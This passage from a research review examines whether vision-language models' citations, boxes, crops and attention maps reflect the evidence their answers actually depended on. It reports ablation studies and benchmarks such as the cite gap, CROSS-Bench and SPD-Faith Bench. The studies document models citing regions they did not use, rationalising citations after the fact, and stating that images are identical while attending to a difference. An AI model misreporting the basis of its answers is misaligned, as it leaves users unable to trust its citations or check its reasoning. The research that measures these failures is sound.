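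The matching step makes false citations harder to detect, because the software pairs every quotation with some region of the document. Even an invented quotation ends up on a plausible part of a page, when its absence from the document ought to expose it. Only 15% to 40% of the quotations appeared word for word within a single region, though some of the others were exact but ran across two regions. The similarity score offers a partial safeguard. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 20% of Qwen3.5-27B's citations with the highest similarity, the share that matched crucial evidence rose from 30.6% to 43.6%.

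Quotations also helped little with pictures, since a figure with no caption has nothing to quote. When Qwen3.5-27B cited evidence with quotations instead of coordinates, its recall rose from 5.7% to 43.8% for text but only from 11.3% to 12.7% for figures.

Numbered regions would avoid that problem, but Liu and colleagues didn't test them. The "region labels" in their title are human annotations for training, not numbers on a page. They only suggest, among the limitations, that a model could name one of the parser's regions directly. That looks practical, since 388 regions over a median of 34 pages is about 11 marks per page. The numbers would have to be unique across the document, or the answer would also have to give the page.

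Coordinates can also work. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them to reach a recall of 68.9% on CiteVQA's single-document questions, higher than any of the open models reached with quotations. In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to cite boxes on screenshots of Wikipedia pages, and it located 80.4% of the evidence. That test was much easier than CiteVQA because the model chose among five screenshots, and a box counted if its IoU was at least 0.3 or its centre fell inside the right region. Scores of 80.4% under that rule, 8.1% under CiteVQA's and 22.77 under ChartLens's can't be ranked against one another because the rules differ.

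### Numbered text and labelled support

According to Liu and colleagues, DLaVA, a system by Mohammadshirazi and colleagues, uses software to detect the text on a page and tag each piece with an identifier, and the model then names the piece that contains its answer. A related system, ARIAL, doesn't use identifiers. It searches the page for the answer's wording after the model has written the answer, so its citation is post-hoc.

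Both systems handle questions whose answers appear word for word on the page, such as the total on a receipt. Relevance is easy to check for these questions because the cited text should match the answer. But the place where an answer is printed isn't always the evidence for it. If someone asks which supplier charged the most, a reader needs to see the charges, not just the supplier's name, to check the answer. Most CiteVQA questions are of this harder kind, and their evidence can be spread over several elements and pages.

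In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier method called MAVIS. They numbered every text block and figure in a document and asked the model to end each sentence with the numbers of those that support it. They used this adapted version as a baseline for their own method, which takes citations from the model's attention instead.

None of these citations shows the reader how to use a region. *VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each cited box one of three labels. Quotation means the region states the information directly, Compression means the answer condenses it, and Inference means the answer needs a comparison, calculation or other reasoning. In the umbrella chart, a citation for "September sold 120" would be labelled Quotation, and the reader need only read the bar. For "September sold the most", bars 7 and 8 would be labelled Inference, so the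 reader would know to compare them.

To train and test this, Wei and colleagues assembled 3,941 questions about complete scientific papers, with 8,523 labelled regions. About 77% of the regions are Quotations, 20% Inferences and 3% Compressions. Their system, VisProve, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with two added components. One estimates where the relevant evidence is and reads the image features there, and the other estimates which of the three labels applies. Both estimates influence each word the model writes.

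The strictest score requires the page, section, region and label to match the annotations. It rose from 3.52 to 5.48 out of 100 when Wei and colleagues added the two components to a model trained on the same data. The score for pages alone barely changed, from 75.00 to 75.73, so both versions usually found the right page but got other parts of the citation wrong. In one case, VisProve read a chart correctly but cited the paragraph next to it. Wei and colleagues point out that a region outside the annotations may still be valid evidence, so the strict score understates how often the citations would help a reader. They also tested *Chain of Evidence* on their questions, and it scored only 1.55 for regions even when it had identified exactly the right pages. This suggests that skill at marking evidence with boxes on Wikipedia pages doesn't transfer well to scientific papers.

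VisProve's design also allows the region cited for an answer to differ from the region used to produce it. The component that locates evidence has an internal box, which determines the image features used to generate the next word. The model writes the box that the reader sees separately, as text. Training encourages the two boxes to agree but doesn't guarantee it. The labels don't show how the model reached its answer either. "Inference", for example, describes how a region can support an answer, not what the model did with that region.

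### What a match with the annotations establishes

A citation that matches the annotated evidence is rarely a lucky guess. In a document with 388 regions, a random choice would pick a particular one about 0.3% of the time. A match therefore shows that the system has connected the answer with a region that supports it. Readers can check the answer against that region, which may be enough if they only need to know whether the answer is true.

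A quotation that matches the annotated region doesn't show that the model's answer came from there. The clearest evidence is from the retrieval controls, in which software given only the question and the model's finished answer matched the annotations about as often as the model's own quotations did. A model can also answer from memory or from another part of the document, then use that answer to find the right region.

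Training can widen the gap between relevance and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, using this reward:

r = (a / 5) × (e_rel + e_cov) / 10

Here a is a judge's grade for the answer, and e_rel and e_cov are its grades for the relevance and completeness of the retrieved regions, all from 0 to 5. Training raised recall from 39.9% to 51.3% and reduced attribution hallucination from 41.2% to 28.4%. Most of the gain in recall came from citing more regions, 4.6 per response instead of 2.1. When the researchers cut the trained model's citations back to the original number, its recall was about 31%, lower than before training. The reward doesn't depend on what the model used to reach its answer, so a model that answered from memory and then quoted passages that agreed would still get full marks.

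A mismatch between the cited and annotated evidence can show that a citation misreports the source of an answer. GPT-5.4 could hardly have produced ten correct hourly rates without reading the table that contains them, yet it cited a table with different rates. It either wrote the wrong coordinates for the right table or produced a citation without regard to where the figures came from. Other mismatches are harmless, as when a document repeats a fact and the model cites the copy that the annotators didn't choose.

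CiteVQA's annotations are based on a test of dependence, since an element counts as crucial only if hiding it made a model fail. But that model was used to build the benchmark and wasn't the one giving the citations. To test whether a citation is faithful, researchers have to hide the cited region from the model that cited it.

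## Blacking out the cited regions to see whether the answer changes

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran this test on models that answer questions about videos. The models have 2 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial models most people use. Before each answer, the video models write a short chain of steps, each containing a question such as "Where is the white dog?", an intermediate answer, a time span and the coordinates of a box. They cite boxes rather than numbered marks, but the same experiment would work with marks.

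### The cite gap

The researchers ran each model three times on every question:

1. The model answers from the original video, sampled as 16 frames. A program saves the answer and the cited boxes.
2. The program blacks out those boxes, and the model answers again from the start.
3. The program restores the video and blacks out boxes of the same sizes at random positions on the same frames. The model answers a third time.

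They then took the questions that the model got right in the first run and computed the cite gap:

cite gap = f_cited − f_elsewhere

f_cited is the share of those correct answers that became wrong when the cited boxes were blacked out, and f_elsewhere is the share that became wrong when the other boxes were blacked out instead. This is a comprehensiveness test with a built-in comparison, but it counts changed answers rather than measuring changes in probability. It needs no human annotation because the regions come from the model's output.

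The third run accounts for the general disruption that black rectangles cause because ordinary videos don't contain them. The subtraction works as long as the rectangles are about equally disruptive in both places.

### Two kinds of video

CLEVRER consists of computer-generated videos in which simple objects move and collide. Each question comes with a program that works out the answer from the scene, and the researchers turned its steps into exact citations for training. NExT-QA has real videos, mostly of people and animals, but no annotated evidence, so a larger model wrote the steps after seeing the correct answer. Grounding DINO then drew a box around each thing the steps named. Most test questions from both datasets offered several possible answers, and the models accepted or rejected each one separately.

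The table shows how many of every 1,000 correct answers became wrong.

| Videos and models | Cited boxes blacked out | Equal areas blacked out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, five models | 97 | 45 |
| NExT-QA, five models | 23 | 21 |
| CLEVRER, one model trained on both datasets | 165 | 77 |
| NExT-QA, the same model | 28 | 25 |

On CLEVRER, blacking out the cited boxes changed about twice as many answers as blacking out other places. On NExT-QA, it made almost no difference. The two groups of five models only partly overlap, but the last two rows come from a single model with the same weights, so differences between models can't explain the contrast.

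In one CLEVRER item, the model had to say what caused a rubber sphere to hit a green cube. It cited the objects in an earlier collision, and its answer changed when those boxes were blacked out but not when other boxes were. In a NExT-QA item about what a baby does as a dog walks away, the model correctly put its boxes on the baby, but it still gave the right answer when those boxes were blacked out.

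The boxes passed a grounding check on both datasets. On CLEVRER, four of the five models placed 76% to 78% of their boxes on the object they named. On NExT-QA, 60% to 62% of the boxes matched the detector's, compared with 17% to 19% for random boxes of the same size. The check is lenient, because when one of the researchers inspected 301 NExT-QA steps by eye, the box was on the named thing in only 52% of them. But misplaced boxes don't explain the small cite gap. Where every box matched the detector's, the gap was still between −0.001 and 0.011.

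Several other explanations for the small gap between cited and random boxes also fail. The models did largely ignore the NExT-QA videos, since blacking out every frame made only 29% of their correct answers wrong. But even among those video-dependent answers, blacking out the cited boxes made 4.5% wrong, compared with 3.9% for other places. The gap was also small on options that the models correctly accepted (3.6% compared with 2.9%), so it can't be explained by correct rejections, which rarely change, diluting the result. The comparison was weak on NExT-QA because the cited boxes are large and the random ones covered 38% to 40% of the same area, but the gap was still at most 0.006 where the two didn't overlap at all. Whatever the comparison, the cited boxes can't account for more than the 23 answers per 1,000 that changed when they were blacked out.

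### What a positive gap means

A CLEVRER scene is mostly empty floor, so a random black box usually hides no object. A positive gap could therefore mean only that objects matter more than floor. To check this, the researchers looked only at cases where the random box landed on another object. The gap remained for the four models trained on CLEVRER citations, at 0.034 to 0.083. It nearly disappeared for the fifth, which was trained only on NExT-QA and placed 15% of its boxes on the object it named. That model's original gap of 0.030 was therefore not evidence of faithful citation.

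The size of a gap also depends on how easily black boxes disturb the model. The gap for the model in the table's third row fell from 0.089 to 0.042 after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. The model had become harder to disturb in general, since the damage done by random boxes also fell by half. The cited boxes still broke about twice as many answers as the random ones, so the smaller gap doesn't show a loss of faithfulness.

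Models that cite nothing depend on the same evidence. Blacking out the annotated evidence in CLEVRER, again compared with equal areas elsewhere, gave a gap of 0.063 for the model before any of this training, 0.097 to 0.119 for versions trained to answer without writing steps, and 0.062 to 0.094 for the citing models. So a positive cite gap shows that the model's boxes point at pixels its answers need, but not that it worked out those answers through the steps it wrote, because it might need the same pixels just as much without writing any steps.

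The gap is also an average, so a reader can't tell from it whether a particular citation is faithful. Even on CLEVRER, about 900 of every 1,000 correct answers stayed correct when their cited boxes were blacked out.

### Removing the object from every frame

Many of those answers did not change, because a video shows the same thing repeatedly. On NExT-QA, the models cited an object on two frames, but the detector found it on 14 of the 16, so blacking out two frames leaves it visible on a dozen others.

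Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore ran a second test on two of the NExT-QA models. Grounding DINO searched all 16 frames for everything the model had named, and the program blacked out every match along with the cited boxes. For comparison, it placed boxes of the same sizes on the same frames, away from the named things. This time 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, versus 5.5% with the comparison boxes. For options the models had correctly accepted, the figures were 18.0% and 7.6%. The gap persisted when the comparison boxes mostly covered other objects, so covering objects rather than background doesn't fully explain it.

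On CLEVRER, where annotations identify the decisive objects exactly, removing those objects from the whole video made 56.3% of correct answers wrong, while removing equal areas made 6.7% wrong. The removed objects came from the annotations rather than the model's citations, but the result suggests how much a single-frame test can miss.

A small cite gap therefore has two possible explanations. The model may never have used the cited region, or it may have used it and then found the same evidence elsewhere once the region was blacked out. With the original boxes blacked out, the NExT-QA models cited the same spot again in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually cited another place on the same frame, which is consistent with the second explanation. But their citations were unstable anyway. When random boxes were blacked out and the answer stayed the same, the models repeated their original box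 in only 52% to 55% of steps, so the experiments can't settle which explanation is right.

The small gap on NExT-QA is unsurprising because the researchers attached the same steps to a right option and a wrong one in the training data, so nothing in the steps determined the answer. In an audit of 100 training chains, 92 only located things and described them. Real videos may not always give this result, and the researchers didn't test sufficiency or any released model that cites boxes in video. The experiment does show that a detector can approve two sets of citations equally even when the answers depend far more on one set than on the other.

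### Earlier and related tests on still images

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested both directions at once. They used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs in which annotations list the objects relevant to each question. A model answered three times: with all the objects in the photograph, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer passed if

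answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant)

Each condition detects failures that the other misses. For example, a model that ignores the photograph gives the same answer every time, so it meets the first condition but fails the second.

Most models at the time of the test received a photograph as a list of detected objects, so the researchers left objects off the list instead of blacking out parts of the image. A current multimodal model receives patches of the whole image, which makes it harder to remove an object cleanly.

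The nine models passed the test on 23% to 36% of questions, and the most accurate model did not have the highest pass rate. OSCAR+ answered about 70% of questions correctly but still got 50% right when shown only irrelevant objects, and only 29% of its correct answers passed. VLR, which follows explicit steps from object to object, was right 57% of the time, and 43% of its correct answers passed. The rule is harsh on yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses after losing its evidence will often repeat its first answer by luck.

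The models in this test didn't cite anything. Reich and colleagues measured whether answers depended on what annotators considered relevant, while the cite gap measures whether answers depend on what the model itself names. Reich and colleagues also warn that the annotations can be incomplete. If a question is about the colour of a football player's shirt and the annotation lists only one player, the colour is still visible on his teammates after he is removed.

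The same problem occurs on a larger scale in documents, which often repeat a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) compared hiding the annotated region with hiding every copy of the fact. For 41% to 56% of the questions with repeated evidence, the single-region test classed the region as unnecessary even though hiding all the copies changed the answer. EVICT, which hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer doesn't change, would therefore withhold many well-supported answers on such documents.

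The experiments included GPT-6.1, a much larger model than those in the video study. It still correctly answered 28.4% of the control questions after the annotated evidence was hidden, although nobody could answer them without the document. The paper had set a limit of 20% for treating the test as valid, so GPT-6.1's results are only a rough check. When the test used boxes that a model had drawn itself, the outcome depended mostly on errors in the boxes' positions. If a box misses the relevant table cell, blacking out the box leaves the evidence visible, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model read that cell.

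*DocAttriBench* (2026) adds the sufficiency test that the video study lacked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the answer a slightly higher probability when it saw only the annotated evidence than when it saw the whole page. Hiding only the evidence lowered the answer's probability in 98.8% of cases. For a typical token (a word or word fragment), the probability fell to roughly 40% of its former level. Measuring probabilities detects smaller effects than counting changed answers, but users of commercial models often can't obtain these probabilities. The evidence again came from the benchmark, not from the model's own citations.

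### Replacing the crops a model asks for

Some models can request a crop, an enlarged piece of the image, before they answer. The requested crop is a kind of citation, and an experimenter can replace it with something else.

In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of small details in crowded scenes, GPT-5.4 answered 31.2% of questions correctly with the crops it requested and 8.3% when every crop was blacked out. Blurred crops gave 11.3%, so the loss wasn't just a reaction to black images. Crops from random places gave 23.7%, which was better than having no crops. GPT-5.4 therefore depended heavily on receiving sharp crops, but choosing where to crop added only about 7.5 points to its score.

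Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, got a very different result with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two smaller models that also zoom in. They replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the image. On V*, a test of small details in large photographs, accuracy fell by only 1.1 and 1.6 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Inserting small mistakes into the models' written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

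One reason may be that the researchers kept the written reasoning when they swapped the crops. If a model had already written "the helmet is green" after seeing the real crop, it could answer from that sentence. Both models also had the full photograph. The crops may therefore have been redundant, as the two cited frames were in NExT-QA, and the small drop can be interpreted in the same two ways.

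### Training on hidden evidence

Developers can also hide evidence during training to discourage answers that don't depend on it. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used three versions of each training example. The first left the image intact, and the model had to answer and box its evidence. The second hid the relevant regions, and the correct response was "unknown". The third hid irrelevant regions, and the model had to answer as usual, so that it couldn't learn to say "unknown" whenever it saw a covered patch. When the evidence was hidden, the reward penalised any guess, and correct guesses most, since a correct answer without evidence must come from a shortcut or luck.

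The trained model was tested on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. With that evidence hidden, it declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT and 33.1% for DeepEyes, two models without this training. It declined 61.4% of the time when the whole image was replaced with another, so it wasn't merely reacting to covered patches. It still answered more than a third of the questions whose evidence was missing.

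The model's boxes also improved. A combined score for correct answers with well-placed boxes rose from 0.7 to 35.5 out of 100. A version trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty for guessing scored 20.9, but it also lacked the reward for choosing the right region, so the comparison can't show how much the hidden-evidence examples contributed.

Training a model to answer "unknown" when something important is covered complicates later testing. The model will have a large cite gap because its correct answers turn into refusals. That would show that it can detect missing evidence, but wouldn't prove that it relies on the same evidence when nothing is covered.

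*Evidence-RL* (2026) trains without refusals. For each answer the model produces, it measures how much support the answer loses when a region Ω disappears:

s(Ω) = log p(answer | image, question) − log p(answer | image without Ω, question)

The reward is higher if removing a likely evidence region reduces support for a correct answer more than removing other regions of similar size does. This applies the logic of the cite gap to probabilities. To avoid the artificial look of a black box, the method replaces the region's visual tokens, which are the model's internal representation of it, with the average of their neighbours. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 67.1. But the evidence regions came from existing object annotations, not from citations, so the improvement in answers doesn't show whether the model would cite its evidence faithfully.

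Training a model to choose much more informative crops can leave its answers only slightly more dependent on them. Liu and colleagues, who swapped the crops, trained a model to request small crops that were enough to answer the question on their own. On V*, a judge model could answer from these crops alone 75.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner's crops. Yet swapping the trained model's crops for wrong ones lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 points. On two sets of even larger images, the overall drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

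### Running the test with numbered marks

No published study appears to have measured the cite gap for Set-of-Marks prompting, so the evidence on whether its citations are faithful is indirect. The experiments with GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.1 didn't measure it either, since they hid requested crops and regions of documents, not numbered regions of an image. *OmniTrace* (2026) has the closest set-up. It includes questions that each come with 15 numbered pieces of a document, about five of them images. In one of its baselines, the model answers first and is then asked to cite pieces by number.

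Marks would make the test more precise because the software has the exact outline of each region, so a badly drawn box can't leave the evidence exposed. They would also make the result harder to interpret, because each citation involves both a region and a printed number, and either could have influenced the answer.

In the umbrella chart, the model answered "B, see mark 7", where B was September. An experimenter could make three different changes, each with a matching change to a bar that the model didn't cite:

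| Change to the cited mark | Matching change | What extra wrong answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hide bar 7, keep its number | Hide an equal strip over bar 3, keep its number | The answer depended on what the bar showed |
| Keep bar 7, remove its number | Remove the number 3 | The label itself influenced the answer |
| Hide bar 7 and remove its number | Do both to bar 3 | The answer depended on the bar, the label or both |

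Blacking out the region while keeping its number is the main test of faithfulness. Removing only the number is a useful check because it leaves the evidence intact. Removing both takes away the most information but can't separate the region's influence from the number's, so it is worth adding only if the separate changes have little effect.

SelfMark generates its own marks inside the model. Liu and colleagues tested whether the positions of these marks mattered by flipping them left to right, so that they no longer matched the correct parts of the image. In route planning, this did as much harm as removing the marks. In counting, the average error stayed at 14.4 objects after the flip but rose to 16.7 when the marks were removed. For counting, the model apparently used the number of dots, not their positions. Deleting the dots alone would have shown that the answers depended on them, but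 a reader might have wrongly concluded that the answers depended on the dotted objects.

The answer should not be a mark's number. If the question is "Which bar is tallest?" and the correct reply is "7", removing the number makes that reply impossible, and the answer will change regardless of what the model relied on. Answer options such as A, B and C avoid this. A number printed halfway up a bar also indicates the bar's height after the bar is blacked out, so on a chart it is better to print all the numbers in a row beneath the bars, in both the original and the altered versions.

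The experimenter should black out the region before drawing the marks, or the black patch may cover the label. Where regions overlap, as the tray and the tablecloth did, the experimenter should leave the tray's pixels visible when blacking out the cloth.

As with a bar in the umbrella chart, a black patch in an object's exact shape can reveal what the object is. A rectangle hides the shape but also covers some of the background, and filling the region with surrounding colours leaves a less conspicuous patch. It would be sensible to try two kinds of filling and to trust a gap more if it appears with both. The comparison should use other marked regions of similar size, because a random patch may hide only sky or floor, as it often did in CLEVRER. If the model cites nearly every mark, too few other regions remain to run the test.

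The rest of the scene can also lead a model to give the same answer after the cited region is blacked out. A keyboard on a desk, for example, suggests a mouse even when none is visible. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models said "yes" less often when the object in question was blacked out or replaced with an unrelated one, but the surroundings still made "yes" more likely.

If a model gives the same answer after the regions it cited are hidden, it may have found the same evidence elsewhere in the image, or it may not have used that evidence at all. Marks could help an experimenter tell which, because the model can be asked again which regions it relied on. Suppose it first cites a road sign at mark 4 and then, with that sign hidden, cites a second copy of the sign at mark 9. The experimenter hides both signs and asks again, then repeats the test with two uncited regions hidden instead,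 for comparison. If the answer changes when both signs are hidden, the model probably needed the sign and had been using the second copy. If the answer stays the same with every region that shows the evidence hidden, the model more likely answered from the surroundings or from memory.

A handful of examples won't be enough. If the true rates were like those on CLEVRER, 97 and 45 per 1,000, and changes in the two conditions were independent, a test on 100 correct answers would estimate the 5.2-point gap to within about 7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. With 1,000 correct answers, the margin would be about 2 points. Large commercial models also add noise. In *One Fact, Many Places*, GPT-6.1 switched between right and wrong on 3% of control questions when given the same input twice, which is more than the 2.3% of NExT-QA answers that changed when the cited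 boxes were blacked out. Running the unaltered image a second time would show how much of any change is noise.

The same test works when the model answers from the unmarked image and cites regions afterward. Blacking out those regions in the unmarked image and asking the original question again shows whether the answer needed them.

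## Tests that redirect the evidence, trace attention or question the model's own account

Blacking out a cited region can show that an answer depended on it, but not that the region led the model to favor the answer it supports. Suppose a photograph shows a boy in orange holding a blue umbrella and a woman in black holding a red one. A model says the boy's umbrella is blue. If hiding the woman's umbrella changes that answer, the model depended on evidence about the wrong person. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) uses this pair of umbrellas to introduce CROSS-Bench, a benchmark that tests which answer a piece of evidence leads a model to favor.

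### Moving the evidence to another answer

CROSS-Bench has 28,000 multiple-choice problems about attributes such as colour, counts, spatial relations, and text or charts. A model first answers from the image and question alone. It then answers with an extra observation, such as a reading of one umbrella's colour. On 960 of the problems, the researchers change how the observation relates to the question:

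- The question is about the boy, and the observation is of his umbrella. "Blue" should become more likely.
- The question is still about the boy, but the observation is of the woman's umbrella. The reading "red" is correct but irrelevant, so it should have no effect.
- The question changes to the woman's umbrella, and the observation is the same reading of "red". Now "red" should become more likely.

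The benchmark measures how much valid evidence raises the probability of the correct answer, and how far the probabilities move when the evidence is irrelevant. Two further measures, transfer and leakage, apply when the question changes. Transfer is the new answer's gain divided by the gain that valid evidence originally gave the first answer, capped at 1. Leakage is the first answer's remaining gain divided by that same original gain.

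In an invented example, the observation of the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" from 0.50 to 0.70. After the question changes to the woman, "red" is 0.10 above its starting probability and "blue" is still 0.05 above. Dividing these increases by the original 0.20 gain gives a transfer of 0.5, where the ideal is 1, and a leakage of 0.25, where the ideal is 0.

The researchers gave the same observations to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways:

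| How the observations affect the answer | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 64.9% | | |
| Written into the prompt | 70.7% | 0.107 | 0.899 |
| Unconstrained Fusion | 84.6% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| Capacity-matched Fusion | 84.3% | 0.512 | 0.286 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

The last three are trained add-ons that combine the observations with the model's answer probabilities. RIVET, the researchers' own design, records which object each observation describes and weighs the evidence separately for each possible answer. Capacity-matched Fusion uses the same evidence and training but pools the evidence regardless of which answer it is evaluating.

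Unconstrained Fusion was the most accurate, solving 12 more of the 960 problems than RIVET, but very little of its effect moved to the new answer, so accuracy doesn't show whether evidence helps the answer it supports. In another test, shuffling the links between observations and objects lowered RIVET's accuracy only from 71.3% to 71.0%, but its transfer fell to 0.296.

RIVET and Capacity-matched Fusion received the same readings of the image, so better readings don't explain RIVET's higher transfer (0.651 to 0.512). Correct readings raised the figures only to 0.685 for RIVET and 0.564 for Capacity-matched Fusion. On 320 problems written independently of the benchmark, RIVET again had higher transfer (0.563 to 0.447), but the paired comparison was statistically inconclusive.

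Transfer is an imperfect measure because the starting probabilities come from the original question, so a model that reads the new question directly might favour "red" without using the observation. The researchers therefore also kept the new question fixed and varied only the evidence. Relevant evidence raised the log-probability of the correct answer by about the same amount with RIVET (0.229) and Capacity-matched Fusion (0.225). Evidence about the wrong object or role raised it by 0.022 with RIVET and 0.063 with Capacity-matched Fusion, so mismatched evidence affected RIVET less.

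CROSS-Bench supplies evidence to a model and tracks its effect. It doesn't require the model to cite anything, so a transfer of 0.651 doesn't show whether the model's own citations are faithful.

### Why attention to a region is not proof of its use

Other researchers look for the evidence inside the model. As a model writes each word, attention weights set how much information each layer draws from every visual token and every earlier word. Researchers can display these weights as a heatmap over the image, but the bright areas aren't necessarily the evidence for the answer. The weights don't show what information a layer took from those areas or whether later layers kept it. Layers also attend to different places, so the heatmap depends on which layer the researcher chooses.

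*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' attention with evidence regions that people had marked. In several model families, the deeper layers attended more to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. When the researchers highlighted the attended regions and asked again, accuracy improved. In their first answers, the models had apparently not made full use of evidence they were attending to.

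A heatmap can also miss the regions that matter. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B by dividing each image into 64 cells and greying out the eight with the most attention. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, this changed 18.8% of the correct answers, compared with 8.2% for eight random cells. But on GQA it changed only 3.0%, fewer than the 4.5% for random cells. The researchers had chosen the layer whose attention was best at locating objects, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the GQA result.

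The researchers' own map found more influential regions. They cut the image into horizontal and vertical bands, showed the model each band alone, and asked whether it contained the subject of the question. A cell scores highly if the model answers yes for both its row and its column. Greying out the top eight cells changed 53.4% of correct answers on TextVQA and 22.4% on GQA. The method needs only answer probabilities, and the researchers also ran it on a commercial GPT-6 model. But the map shows where the model recognises relevant content in separate bands, which may not be what it used when it saw the whole image, so the greying-out test is still needed to connect the map with the answer.

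Attention does sometimes fall on the evidence an answer needs. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find relevant regions. When the researchers hid the regions this component attended to most, the model's accuracy on V*, the test of small details in large photographs, fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. The results on GQA probably differ partly because the questions do, since hiding one small detail in V* can remove all the evidence. But the type of question can't be the whole explanation, because *AnswerMap* found regions on GQA that mattered.

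The shape of an attention heatmap is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, even when the attention is concentrated on the right object. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* and found almost no correlation between the concentration of attention and the correctness of the answer. Yet hiding the most-attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models' answers depended on information from those areas, although hiding 30% of an image anywhere would probably lower accuracy somewhat.

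A heatmap over an X-ray can look like a doctor's annotation. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heatmaps overlapped the marked abnormality more than they overlapped control boxes, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the bright patches changed the result. Every multimodal model failed at least one test, while image classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

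### Attention on a difference that the text denies

Sometimes a model attends to the right part of an image and then writes something that contradicts what is there. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases with 3,000 pairs of photographs that are identical except for small edits, which change an object's colour, move it or remove it. Two thirds of the pairs have one difference and the rest have two to five. A model has to compare the pictures to find a difference, so general knowledge helps little.

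For the pairs with one difference, the researchers asked 12 models whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on 5.0% of the easiest pairs and 22.8% of the hardest. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 16.5% and 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less on the hardest pairs (12.2%) than on the easiest (23.0%), but only because it missed more of the differences, calling 90.1% of the hardest pairs the same, compared with 76.0% of the easiest.

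For pairs with several differences, each model first counted them and then described them. GLM-4.5V did best. Its counts scored 92.5 out of 100 for closeness to the true number, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. GPT-4o's figures were 82.0 and 39.3%. Lv and colleagues conclude that the models perceive more than they truthfully report. The gap is weak evidence for this, because a model can guess the right number without finding the differences. The follow-up question also treated the model's count as correct, which would push a model to invent two differences if it had counted three but found only one.

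The attention maps bear more directly on the question. In one example, the heatmap highlights the food that differs between two pictures, yet the model writes that they are identical. In another, attention is spread thinly and the model misses some swapped furniture. Lv and colleagues call the food example definitive proof that the model ignored valid visual signals. But the model might attend to food in any picture, including two identical ones. Mapping attention on an unedited pair would have tested this. Lv and colleagues also present these cases as illustrations and don't count them, so the benchmark doesn't show how common they are.

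One attempt to correct the problem without retraining included strengthening the model's attention to the image as it wrote. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of described differences that were real rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, so about two thirds were still false.

### Training a model to use what it attends to

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains attention and the use of evidence in separate stages. In the first stage, the model produces a special token before reasoning and is trained to direct about 80% of that token's attention to boxes around the relevant evidence. Gemini 3 Flash drew these boxes after it was given the correct answer.

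The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The program hides the boxed evidence and measures how much this changes the model's prediction for each word of its response. It treats words with large changes as dependent on the image. If the answer is correct and those words attend to the image more than twice as much as the others do, the model receives an extra reward. The reward counts attention to any part of the image, so the model can receive it without attending to the evidence.

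Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.3 on seven benchmarks after both stages of training, up from 45.5 before. Ordinary training on the same data reached 48.6. Directing the model's attention to the boxes added 0.6 points to that, and rewarding it for looking at the right moments added another 2.1.

The researchers also measured how often a model states a fact from the image correctly and then uses it. In one geometry problem, Vision-SR1, a rival model, reads an angle as 55° and later gives the same angle as 125°. Gemini 3 Flash judged 788 responses to geometry and other maths problems for errors of this kind:

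| Model | Image facts stated correctly | Stated facts then used correctly | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VPPO training | 65.1% | 62.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Faithful-MR1 training | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% |

*Faithful-MR1* argues that accuracy depends more on using facts than on stating them. The table only partly supports this. Vision-SR1 stated the most facts and used the smallest share of them, but the untrained Qwen model and the version trained with VPPO, another reinforcement-learning method, scored nearly the same on both measures and differed by 15 points in accuracy. A fact counts as "used" if it appears consistently in the written derivation. A model could write a consistent derivation after settling on its answer, so the score doesn't measure whether the answer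 depended on that part of the image.

Training a model to attend to the expected place may also make heatmaps less informative, because a bright spot there could reflect the training more than the reasoning behind a particular answer.

### Asking models what they are missing

Asking a model what input it needs is easier than obtaining its attention weights. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tests the model's answers by withholding part of the input. For example, a model receives a film's plot summary without the poster and names the film's genres. It also predicts which genres it would name with the poster, and states whether the summary is sufficient. The researchers then supply the poster and compare the prediction with the new answer.

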